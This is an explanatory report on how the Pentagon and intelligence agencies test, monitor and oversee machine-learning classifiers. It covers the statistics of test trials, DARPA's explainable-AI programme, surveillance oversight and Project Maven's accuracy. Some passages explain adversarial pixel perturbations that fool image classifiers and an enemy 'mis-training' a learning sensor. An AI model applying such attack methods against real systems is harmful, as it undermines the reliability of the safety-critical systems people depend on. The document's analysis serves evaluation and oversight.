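Testers start from a written requirement. A guided bomb, for example, might have to land within five metres of its aim point nine times out of ten, at any temperature from −20 to 40 degrees. Developmental testers work with the engineers and check the design against the requirement. Operational testers then give the bomb to ordinary crews to see whether it works in realistic conditions. Congress set up an independent office for operational testing in 1983, after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that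 failed its tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

Software testers use a similar method. They give a program inputs for which the specification states the correct output. Whenever programmers change the code, the testers rerun the old cases to check that nothing has stopped working.

A learned model undermines this method in several ways:

- Nobody has written down its behaviour. Engineers can require a classifier to recognise tanks, but they can't list every picture that contains one, so testers have to try examples. A bomb that works at −20 and at 40 degrees will almost certainly work at 10. Success on two pictures is much weaker evidence about a third that looks similar.
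- Conditions in the field differ from the training data. A classifier trained on summer photographs may fail when snow covers the ground.
- The model may change after approval. Engineers retrain it on new data, and some systems go on adjusting their own numbers during use.

The Defense Science Board called the Pentagon's testing methods "inadequate" for software that learns and adapts, because such software gives different answers as it gains experience and testers have no single correct answer to check against. A classifier that is frozen after training doesn't have this problem until somebody retrains it.

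### The envelope of competence

Testing in advance could not cover everything, so the Board also wanted operators to be able to tell during use whether a system was working "within its envelope of competence", meaning the range of conditions it can handle. If it was not, they should be able to step in.

The Board saw several obstacles. A machine may have different sensors from the people working with it and may reach its answer in a very different way. It may not detect that ice is forming on its wing or that an enemy is sending it false GPS signals. Its goal may also differ from its crew's. In many of the 1990s airliner accidents that involved automation, the pilots were trying to do one thing, such as continue a landing, while the flight computer was set to do another, such as abort the landing and climb away.

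Some of the proposed remedies copied the way armed forces learn to trust people. Operators could rehearse missions with the system and receive a history of its training, comparable to a soldier's service record. Others were technical, such as the additional processor already in the Aegis system, which let a crew see the effect of a new function before it went into the working system. The Board also wanted "red teams", independent groups that think like an adversary, to attack each design from the first concept onwards.

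The Board recommended simulating thousands of cases and then running live trials of the most extreme ones to check that the simulation matched reality. This works only if the simulation is accurate, and the Board complained that some programmes did not update their simulations when the design changed. At the 2017 National Academies workshop, Ellen Voorhees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that in her experience synthetic data did not capture the real world adequately. Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland thought it was still worth using if people understood its limits.

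### JASON's doubts about deep learning

The Pentagon's research chief also asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to examine recent progress in AI. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON was enthusiastic about deep learning, which already outperformed people at some kinds of image recognition. But it found deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability.

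To explain why, JASON used a scheme that the computer scientist Mary Shaw proposed in 1990. In her scheme, a field begins as a craft, becomes commercial while relying on rules of thumb, and turns into professional engineering only when it has a science behind it. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage.

Engineers could write the code of a deep-learning program to normal professional standards, but the millions or billions of numbers produced by training made the program hard to test. These numbers depend on the examples, their order and the training method, so two networks trained for the same job may give the same answers in ordinary cases and different answers in rare ones. Nobody can work out from the numbers how a network will behave in general, so JASON called its response to all possible inputs "unknowable". Testers can check what it does with any one picture, but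 a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

JASON heard mainly from academics and received no briefings on the Pentagon's own development programmes, so its judgement was about the technique and not about any military system. It advised writing error rates into requirements and testing systems outside the conditions they were expected to face. It also suggested making a neural network one component of a larger system, with conventional software supervising the network. JASON expected most models to need retraining at least periodically, so the Pentagon could not approve a system just once.

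### Pictures altered to fool a classifier

JASON illustrated the problem with an experiment that Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues had made public in December 2014. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. The researchers calculated a small change to the pixels that would push the network towards a wrong answer, and added it to the photograph. People still saw a panda, but the network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

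The mathematics that adjusts a network's numbers during training to reduce its errors can also be used to adjust a picture to increase them. Suppose a picture is made up of three million numbers, and changing each one slightly moves the network's score by a millionth of a point. The score moves by three points if all the changes push it in the same direction, but typically by less than 0.002 if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel out. Ordinary testing with blurred or grainy pictures can therefore miss the weakness.

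This result poses a problem for the Board's idea that operators should know when a system is facing a case it can't handle. The network gave the wrong answer a far higher confidence score than it had given the right one, so an operator who relied on that score would have trusted the system more when it was wrong.

Agencies had more reason to worry than most companies because their opponents hide, use decoys and send false signals. The Defense Science Board warned that an enemy could also "mis-train" a system that learned during use. For instance, a navy might send harmless boats past a sensor every night until the software learned to ignore them, then send an armed one.

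The panda experiment left open whether an enemy could paint a missile launcher so that a drone's software would miss it. The researchers knew the network's parameters and could change every pixel of the image. Someone hiding a launcher could usually do neither, and the paint would have to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Keeping the model secret makes such an attack harder, though perhaps not by much. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE told the 2017 workshop that adversaries could easily extract information from a trained model. He added that companies had little economic incentive to work on the problem, so progress would need more investment.

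### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose testers want to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a classifier makes a mistake less than once in 1,000 cases. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which gives 2,995 trials

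The table shows how the number grows as the claim becomes more demanding, and what happens if the testers plan to allow one failure.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Firing 2,995 missiles to test one model would be too expensive. Archived pictures are much cheaper, but someone must verify the right answer for each, and the trials must be independent. Suppose the testers use 3,000 video frames from 30 flights. Frames from the same flight share the same weather, ground and camera. If the classifier tends to get either all of a flight's frames right or all of them wrong, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials. Thirty successes can rule out an error rate of 1 in 10, but not 1 in 100.

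The claim also covers only the conditions in the test. Imagine that all 2,995 trials took place in clear weather, but a fifth of the classifier's work turns out to be in snow, where it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Even if its error rate in clear weather is 1 in 1,000, its overall error rate is:

(0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.0108, or about 1 in 93

That is more than ten times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out, and they could not have predicted it from their results. To make the same claim about snow, they would need another 2,995 trials in snow.

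Retraining creates a new model, so strictly speaking the count of test results starts again from zero. Testers can reuse their old test pictures only if the engineers have neither trained on them nor used them to choose between versions.

An error rate measured in testing is even less useful against a deliberate opponent. A rate of 1 in 1,000 describes cases drawn at random, but an enemy who finds one disguise that works can use it every time.

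### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

If trials can't cover every input, knowing why a model gives its answers might help people predict where it will fail. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) announced a programme in August 2016 partly for this purpose. The users DARPA had in mind were an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a program's recommendation and a test operator deciding how to use a new autonomous system on future missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) says that these users would know their subject but not machine learning, and that the system would also have to show them how uncertain it was. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), by the programme's manager, Gunning, lists the questions such a user would want answered, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an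 error?"

DARPA acknowledged that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. It therefore invited several approaches:

- Deep explanation modifies deep learning so that parts of the network correspond to things people recognise, or trains a second network to produce explanations.
- Interpretable models use methods with a readable structure, such as short lists of rules, even if they are somewhat less accurate.
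- Model induction treats the original model as a sealed box. A program varies the inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

The research teams were to spend 18 months on problems they chose themselves and then 30 months on shared problems set by a government evaluator. Some problems involved finding events of interest in a mixture of media, and others involved the decisions of a simulated autonomous system.

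Explanations of this kind can help testers find faults. If one shows that a tank classifier relies on the mud around the vehicle, the testers know to test it with tanks on paved roads. But an explanation does not measure how often the classifier is wrong. In model induction, the simpler model is also only an approximation and may be misleading in the unusual cases that testers most need to understand.

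DARPA's research on explainable AI ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews its successes and failures. The research did not remove the need for other kinds of testing. Five years after it ended, the Pentagon was still looking for a standard way to test whether its AI models worked.

### The case for small pilots

Some people thought the Pentagon would learn more by giving early versions to a few users than by testing for years in advance. The Defense Science Board also argued this, alongside its warnings. During the wars of the previous decade, the Pentagon's organisation for defeating roadside bombs had often followed a "try a little, buy a little" approach. In some projects, developers and troops worked together on design, trials and tactics, and kept changing them as the enemy changed its methods. The Board wanted such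 projects to be judged mainly by the time from concept to first use.

Commercial software companies similarly released a basic version early, added functions in small steps and tested between releases. The Board thought the Pentagon's strict separation of developmental from operational testing hindered this approach. Operators would also have to stop expecting weapons that "just work" and spend time helping to improve them.

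EMBERS, the system that forecast protests, supports the argument. In live use it had trouble with dates written as hashtags, which nobody was likely to have included in a test beforehand. EMBERS could improve because newspapers soon reported whether a protest had taken place and a wrong forecast did little harm. For similar reasons, the Board suggested starting with military logistics, where experts can easily judge a supply plan and users can go back to the previous version if an update works badly.

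In many intelligence and targeting tasks, analysts seldom find out whether the software was right. In a pilot with live weapons, the errors that developers learn from can kill people. A safer pilot runs the classifier in the background while staff keep deciding by their existing methods, then compares the results. This tests the software in real conditions before anyone acts on its mistakes. Project Maven's field trials later gave the Pentagon a chance to try releasing software early, on drone video.

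### Testing with a smaller test office

The Pentagon took more than eight years to turn the Board's recommendations on testing into detailed rules. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and set procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covered earlier testing, during development.

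Within months, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that had written the manual. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

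Reports that the staff had been halved are roughly right, although the figures depend on who is counted. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a fall from 94 people to 46, including military staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts, and the figures in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The testing office therefore regained some of the lost posts. Critics in Congress used a starting figure of 126, which makes the cut look larger.

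The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the staff cuts were only one of several factors. The lawmakers quoted the auditors' warning that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff had taken on programmes outside their expertise. The lawmakers also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

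Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* said the cut could get weapons into service faster but might remove independent oversight. A system that changes needs repeated testing, so a shortage of testers matters more for AI than for a bomb whose design stays the same. None of this shows that any particular AI system went into use untested.

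The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added time pressure. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a new board can waive testing requirements not set by law, and the Pentagon must adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. To complete 2,995 trials in that time, testers would have to check about 100 answers a day for one task in one set of conditions.

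Automation may be the only way to test at that speed. In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common system for evaluating AI models. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a system that would test new models continuously, simulate failing networks and attack the models with hostile inputs. It would also compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, a comparison missing from the published research on real targeting. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reported that the project, called Mystic Depot, would cover work up to top secret level and use tests that developers could not easily game. The system would meet many of the Board's and JASON's demands, but so far the agencies have only asked for proposals.

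Even a well-tested system needs monitoring once it is in use, and the Pentagon's record on this is mixed. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO auditors questioned officials from ten projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is part of the purpose of testing. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, which is more worrying. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a classifier in service, its users may not find out that conditions have changed since testers measured its error rate.

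## Who could check secret systems

An agency that tests and monitors its own classifiers also decides whether the results are good enough. If the classifiers are secret, only outsiders with security clearances can question that decision. In 2015, the United States and Britain each had several oversight bodies with cleared members, but their main job was to check whether the agencies obeyed the law, not whether an algorithm worked.

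### The overseers of 2015

Four kinds of American overseer could look inside an intelligence agency:

- Inspectors general audit an agency from within and can examine its files, staff and contracts. The president chose the CIA's, with the Senate's approval. The NSA's director still chose his own in 2015, although Congress had voted the year before to change that.
- The House and Senate intelligence committees have a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed", but they depended on the agencies to tell them things. In 2012 NSA auditors counted 2,776 breaches of the rules in a year. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, received their report only after the Washington Post asked her staff about it in 2013.
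- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges who approve surveillance under the act of the same name, usually after hearing only the government's side. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Post in 2013 that the court could not investigate violations itself and had to rely on what the government reported.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its members could read classified files and publish their conclusions, but nobody had to follow their advice. In January 2014 a majority found that the NSA had no adequate legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and the NSA went on doing so for almost two more years.

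In Britain, nine members of the two houses of Parliament sat on the Intelligence and Security Committee. They routinely saw highly classified material and had a small staff that included one investigator, according to the committee's report *Privacy and Security* (2015). The agencies could ask the committee to black out parts of its reports, but they had to show what harm publication would do. Senior judges, most of them retired, served as commissioners who inspected warrants after ministers had signed them. A tribunal heard complaints from the public.

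The two main commissioners' powers had gaps. Neither commissioner appeared to be responsible for radio messages that GCHQ intercepted under a 2006 act. Neither had a statutory duty to oversee bulk personal datasets, large databases mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. Statewatch's *Parliamentary report recommends new law for security agencies* (2015) recorded that the prime minister, David Cameron, closed the second gap on 12 March 2015, the day the committee published its report.

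### Whether a machine's scan invades privacy

After Snowden's leaks, the British committee had to decide whether a state invades someone's privacy when a program scans her email, or only when an official reads it. Its answer rested on a detailed account of how GCHQ intercepted internet traffic:

1. GCHQ chose which "bearers" to access. A bearer is one of the channels carried by a fibre-optic cable, and the internet had about 100,000 of them. GCHQ accessed a small percentage, and the committee blacked out the exact figure.
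2. One system compared the traffic on those bearers with selectors belonging to known targets and collected whatever matched. Another worked on fewer bearers, discarded most of the traffic under a set of selection rules, and kept the rest.
3. Analysts decided which of the matches to open. For the second system, they could open only items that had also passed a further search combining several criteria.

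The committee concluded that GCHQ's interception was neither "blanket" nor "indiscriminate", because only a tiny fraction of what the agency collected was "ever seen by human eyes". On this view, an email's contents are not disclosed to anyone if a program examines it for a fraction of a second and discards it.

Campaigners who gave evidence accepted surveillance of named suspects but rejected bulk interception. Privacy International's *Intelligence and Security Committee Report Exonerates GCHQ For Mass Surveillance Activities* described this as intercepting billions of communications a day and checking them against thousands of selection fields. In *UK Oversight Committee Blesses Bulk Surveillance* (2015), Human Rights Watch doubted that ordinary internet users would see much difference between "bulk" and "blanket". Just Security (2015) argued that mass collection and retention engage the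 right to privacy even if nobody looks at the data, as the EU's highest court had held in a case on stored phone and internet records. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign, compared the scanning to an airport body scanner, which intrudes on passengers even though a machine examines them.

The body scanner comparison is only partly convincing, because the passenger knows about the scan and a guard usually acts on the result. A scan that nobody records or acts on does little harm to the person scanned, though people who know about it may still write less freely. The committee's test has a more serious weakness. The committee was surprised to find that GCHQ valued bulk interception mainly for the information associated with communications, not their content. A classifier such as SKYNET can use metadata to score a whole country's phones without an analyst listening to a single call. If privacy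 is lost only when a human examines the data, almost none of those people has lost any, even though one of them may be listed as a suspected courier.

American rules made a similar distinction in defining "collection". Under a 1982 Pentagon regulation, an agency had "collected" information about an American only when an employee received it for use in official duties. Data gathered electronically also had to be in intelligible form. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. After Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA held millions of Americans' phone records, Clapper explained that by collection he had meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. The Pentagon replaced the regulation in August 2016. Under the new manual, an agency collects information when it receives it, whether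 or not it keeps it. Separate rules continued to govern much of the NSA's interception.

These definitions affected what overseers could find out. From 2006 the NSA automatically checked each day's incoming American phone records against an alert list. It told the surveillance court that every number on the list met the required standard of suspicion. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers did, or about 11 per cent. The NSA explained that its staff had thought the standard applied only to searches of archived records, not to automatic checks of new ones. Judge Walton did not accept this reading. For more than two years, the court had been approving a program that worked differently from how the NSA had described it.

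David Anderson, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation and a barrister with full security clearance, published *A Question of Trust* in June 2015. He accepted that bulk interception was useful, citing six short case summaries from GCHQ, but he called the existing law "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable" because almost nobody could understand it. He wanted judges instead of ministers to approve warrants, and a single stronger body to replace the commissioners. The parliamentary committee also wanted one new, clearer law but preferred to leave warrants with ministers. Anderson's proposals did more to help an outsider check the agencies, because a minister is responsible for the agency whose warrant he signs.

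In 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights took a middle position on scanning in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It ruled that the right to privacy applies from the moment of interception, and that the intrusion grows as the state selects, examines and stores the material. It held that states may intercept in bulk, but that Britain's system before 2016 had lacked independent authorisation and proper control over selectors. This is a better rule than either side's in 2015, because it covers automated scoring without treating a discarded email like one an analyst has read.

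### A technical alternative to bulk collection

If software could pick out only suspects' communications, the argument over collecting everyone else's would matter much less. In January 2014 President Obama asked whether software could make it easier for the agencies to collect on particular targets instead of in bulk. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) answered his question. Its panel of scientists and engineers called collection "bulk" if a significant share of the stored data had nothing to do with current targets.

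They found that no software could fully replace bulk collection, because an agency can't go back and record the past. If police identify a bomber on Tuesday and the agency starts monitoring his phone that day, it will learn whom he calls from then on. It can learn whom he called in the previous month only from records it stored before it knew who he was.

This finding was narrower than headlines such as R&D World's *NRC finds No Alternative to Bulk Data Collection* (2015) implied. The panel did not decide whether knowledge of the past was worth the cost to privacy, and it thought better software could make targeted collection more effective. If an agency did keep bulk data, the panel proposed three automated controls on its use:

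- Isolation would keep the data in a separate system that staff could reach only through an approved program.
- Restriction would let that program run only permitted kinds of query, such as a list of the contacts of an approved number.
- Auditing would record every query and search the records for misuse.

SC Magazine's *National Research Council finds no alternative for bulk data collection* pointed out that agencies could publish how the controls worked without revealing any targets, so that independent experts could check the design. That would have been better than asking the public to trust each analyst. The alert list would probably have failed such a check from the start, since a program can easily block searches for unapproved numbers.

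But the controls check whether a query is permitted, and a permitted query can still give wrong answers. An agency could run a classifier over 55 million phones as one approved query, properly isolated and logged. An auditor could learn from the log who ran it and when, but not how many of the highest-scoring people were innocent.

### What the USA FREEDOM Act changed

On 2 June 2015 President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records from 29 November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask the surveillance court to approve a "specific selection term", such as a number reasonably suspected of links to international terrorism. The companies then handed over the records of that number's contacts and of those contacts' contacts.

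Two steps can still cover many people. If every phone has 40 contacts and none overlap, one approved number leads to 40 + 40² = 1,640 others. A third step, which the NSA had been allowed until early 2014, would add 64,000. In 2017 the NSA received more than 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets.

The change still mattered for machine learning, because a classifier like SKYNET needs a whole population's records, and after November 2015 this authority gave the NSA only records connected to suspects' phones. The act did not protect people abroad, so the NSA could go on analysing Pakistani phone records as before.

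Two other provisions made the surveillance court a little more open. In cases raising a new or significant legal question, its judges had to appoint an outside expert to present arguments, unless they found this inappropriate. The government also had to declassify the court's important opinions as far as practical, or publish a summary. In 2018 the NSA said that companies in the phone-records system had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had gathered under the act since 2015. It closed the program in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

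### What an analyst had to disclose about a score

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which Clapper reissued on 2 January 2015, sets the standards for American intelligence analysis. Several of its requirements apply to a judgement based on a classifier's score, although it does not mention machine learning. The analyst must describe the quality and credibility of the data and the method, explain how uncertain the judgement is, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations.

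The directive also assigns percentage ranges to expressions of likelihood. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Under one assumption about SKYNET, one flag in 89 is correct. An analyst with no other evidence would then have to write that there is "almost no chance" that a flagged phone belongs to a courier.

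An analyst could easily mistake a score for a probability. Even if 95 per cent of the trees in a random forest classify a phone's owner as a courier, the owner may well not be one, because couriers are so rare. To turn the score into one of the directive's phrases, the analyst needs to know how often phones with such scores have belonged to couriers.

Directive 203 set stricter requirements for algorithms than one would expect from a document that doesn't mention them. But it covers only written analysis, such as an assessment for the White House, and an agency can put a phone under surveillance without writing any. Each agency also graded its own analysis against the directive's standards.

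### One flagged phone

Suppose a classifier ranks a Peshawar lorry driver's phone among the top 500 in Pakistan. A contractor wrote the software, and the training labels came from old intelligence reports. An NSA analyst puts the phone under surveillance. The table is based on the legal powers each overseer had in 2015. No public record shows that any of them asked these questions about SKYNET.

| Overseer | False alarm rate | Source of the labels | Contractor's role |
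|---|---|---|---|
| NSA inspector general | Yes, if somebody had measured it, or by ordering a test | Yes, on request | Yes, from the contract |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Only if they knew to ask and the NSA had measured it | On request | On request, or from budget papers |
| Surveillance court | No | No | No |
| Privacy board | Only if it chose to review the program and the NSA had measured it | On request | On request |
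| British committee and commissioners | Only if GCHQ used the list and the NSA shared the details | As before | As before |
| The driver | No | No | No |

The surveillance court would see nothing at first because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did not cover foreign phone records gathered in Pakistan. If the NSA later collected the driver's emails from an American company, it would use Section 702 of the act, which lets it target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The judges would approve the general rules for choosing targets once a year, but they would not see the driver's name or score.

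The privacy board might have been the best placed to help, since it covered counterterrorism and could publish its findings. But in December 2015, Congress barred it from obtaining information about covert action, the legal category that includes the CIA's secret operations. If the driver's file went to the CIA for such an operation, the board could not find out how it was used.

At least three American bodies could have learned the error rate, but none had a duty to ask for it. A compliance audit would have checked whether the analyst was authorised, recorded a reason and stayed within the rules. If she did all of this for 89 flagged phones, and only one belonged to a courier, the audit would have found her fully compliant even though the program's precision was about 1 per cent.

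Overseers sometimes measured success in ways that would not have distinguished a good classifier from a poor one. In his review for 2013, a British commissioner endorsed GCHQ's acquisition of bulk communications data by citing the number of intelligence reports based on it, but a poor classifier can also lead to many reports.

### The agencies' case for secrecy

The agencies argued that publishing their methods would help the people they were looking for. This is a strong reason to keep secret how a classifier identifies couriers, because a courier who learns that the number of phone towers he uses counts against him can leave his phone at home. It is a weaker reason to withhold the classifier's error rate, which would not help him avoid detection, and no reason to withhold it from a cleared investigator.

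Second, they argued that internal controls worked. By 2013 the NSA said that more than 300 of its staff worked on compliance. The Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, five outsiders whom Obama appointed after the leaks, found no evidence that the NSA had abused its powers to target domestic political activity. The British committee found that the agencies did not try to get around the law. Its report also disclosed that British agencies had dismissed staff for improperly looking at personal data, as The Next Web's *UK spies were fired for inappropriately accessing personal data* (2015) reported. The dismissals are evidence that staff could misuse the data and that the agencies checked for misuse.

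There is better evidence for the agencies' position on deliberate misuse than on unnoticed error. In the case of the alert list, government lawyers reported the problem to the court within days of finding it, but it had gone on for more than two years in a program with annual budgets, regular court orders and an inspector general. Compliance staff looked for broken rules, so they would have passed a program that followed every rule but picked the wrong people.

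### Surveillance law and the privacy board in 2026

By 2026 overseers were publishing many more figures about compliance. In April the privacy board's staff reported that targeting under Section 702 followed the rules more than 99 per cent of the time, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The FBI's searches for information on Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, with 98.5 per cent compliance. The post took this as a strong case for renewing the law. It also described limits on sharing Americans' names that the surveillance court had imposed after an outside expert warned of the risk, so the 2015 reform had some effect.

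These percentages cover only what the agencies count as a search. Analysts had been using a filter to narrow their results to particular people, some of them American, without logging this as a separate search. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to this but authorised another year of collection. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cited press reports that the judges counted filtering the results to one American's messages as a search for that person. The dispute closely resembles the one over the alert list 17 years earlier.

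Critics challenged the FBI's claims by quoting the court's objection. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* notes that unlogged searches escape audits and are missing from the annual totals, so part of the fall in those totals since 2023 may be due to how searches were counted. The privacy board's staff reported that the agencies now record use of the filter as separate searches. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the problem was, because the government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary. Two senators were still demanding publication in late October.

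Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continues because the court's March order runs until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Clayton, now Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but warned that companies might stop cooperating. Some senators hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. More than two dozen groups opposed that plan in a letter described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The groups wanted warrants for searches of Americans' messages and an end to the agencies' purchases of personal data from brokers, and argued that AI had made such data much cheaper to analyse. Such purchases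 could give an agency much of the population-wide data that the USA FREEDOM Act had stopped it from collecting.

The privacy board is weaker than it was in 2015. President Trump fired two of its members without cause (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). After the removals in January 2025, the board had one member, two short of a quorum, so its staff issued the April report. The two members sued, and on 17 November 2026 their lawyer told a federal appeals court that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If the government wins, a president will be able to fire the people who investigate his intelligence agencies.

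Britain gave its overseers more independence. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced a "double lock", under which a judge must approve a warrant after the minister signs it, and merged the commissioners into one office with its own panel of technical advisers. Anderson (2023) recalled in *Independent Review the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* that the bill included most of his 125 recommendations. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted such data to train machine-learning models.

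The US Director of National Intelligence issued ethical principles for intelligence agencies' use of AI in 2020, with a list of questions for staff to ask about a model's data, testing and purpose. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a much stricter framework for national security agencies. It classed using AI to label someone a suspected terrorist as "high-impact", which required an agency to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this.

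Under that framework, someone would have had to test the classifier that flagged the lorry driver. But officials could waive the requirements, and the framework gave no outside body the right to see the results. A president can also withdraw such a framework without asking Congress, and in January 2025 Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies.

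## What happened when Project Maven went into operations

Project Maven is the best-documented case of the Pentagon using machine learning in war. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) calls it arguably the American military's most significant AI project. Much of the evidence comes from the reporter Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026. She told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that she spoke every Friday for a year with Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day. Her sources who worked on Maven had reason to praise it, so their accounts of its failures are more credible than those of its successes.

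### From a memo to a war zone in eight months

Robert Work, who had spent two years arguing for rapid adoption, set up the project in a memo of 26 April 2017. Its first task was to automate some of the work of watching drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Work told the team to organise the labelling of old footage, find enough computing power, and add algorithms to systems troops already used, in 90-day sprints. That July, Cukor said he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

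The job required a detector, a classifier that also locates each object in the image. Labellers took frames from archived video, drew a box around each object of interest and chose its type from a list of 38. Engineers trained a model to reproduce those boxes. On new video, the model draws and scores its own boxes, and displays those above a threshold on the analyst's screen. The boxes show the type and location of each object, but not who is driving a vehicle.

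Engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. In December 2017, less than eight months after the memo, the team brought the software to Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed. The software reached the wars in Iraq and Syria the same month. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating it, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson wrote that the operational risks of "messing up" were lower there. This must mean risks to the project and its sponsors, because a mistaken strike is as deadly in Somalia as anywhere else.

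The first models worked badly in new terrain and uncertain conditions, where their detection accuracy was below 30 per cent and at times below 10, according to Manson's book as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the training footage came from. It is also unclear whether "accuracy" meant the share of objects the models found or the share of the boxes they drew that were correct, but either way the first version can't have saved much work. If the models found only 30 per cent of the objects, analysts still had to watch all the video to catch the rest. If only 30 per cent of the boxes were correct, analysts had to dismiss seven false ones for every three that were right.

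JASON had warned in 2017 about conditions that differ from the training data, and the team ran into this problem immediately. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, told Defense One that December that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals absent from the training data. Engineers therefore had to refine the algorithm during the first five days of a deployment. This was an example of the Defense Science Board's "try a little, buy a little" method, but five days left little time to test each retrained version.

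The weakness persisted even as the models improved. Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that did most to develop Maven, could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Its accuracy can also fall below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

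### From a detector to a targeting system

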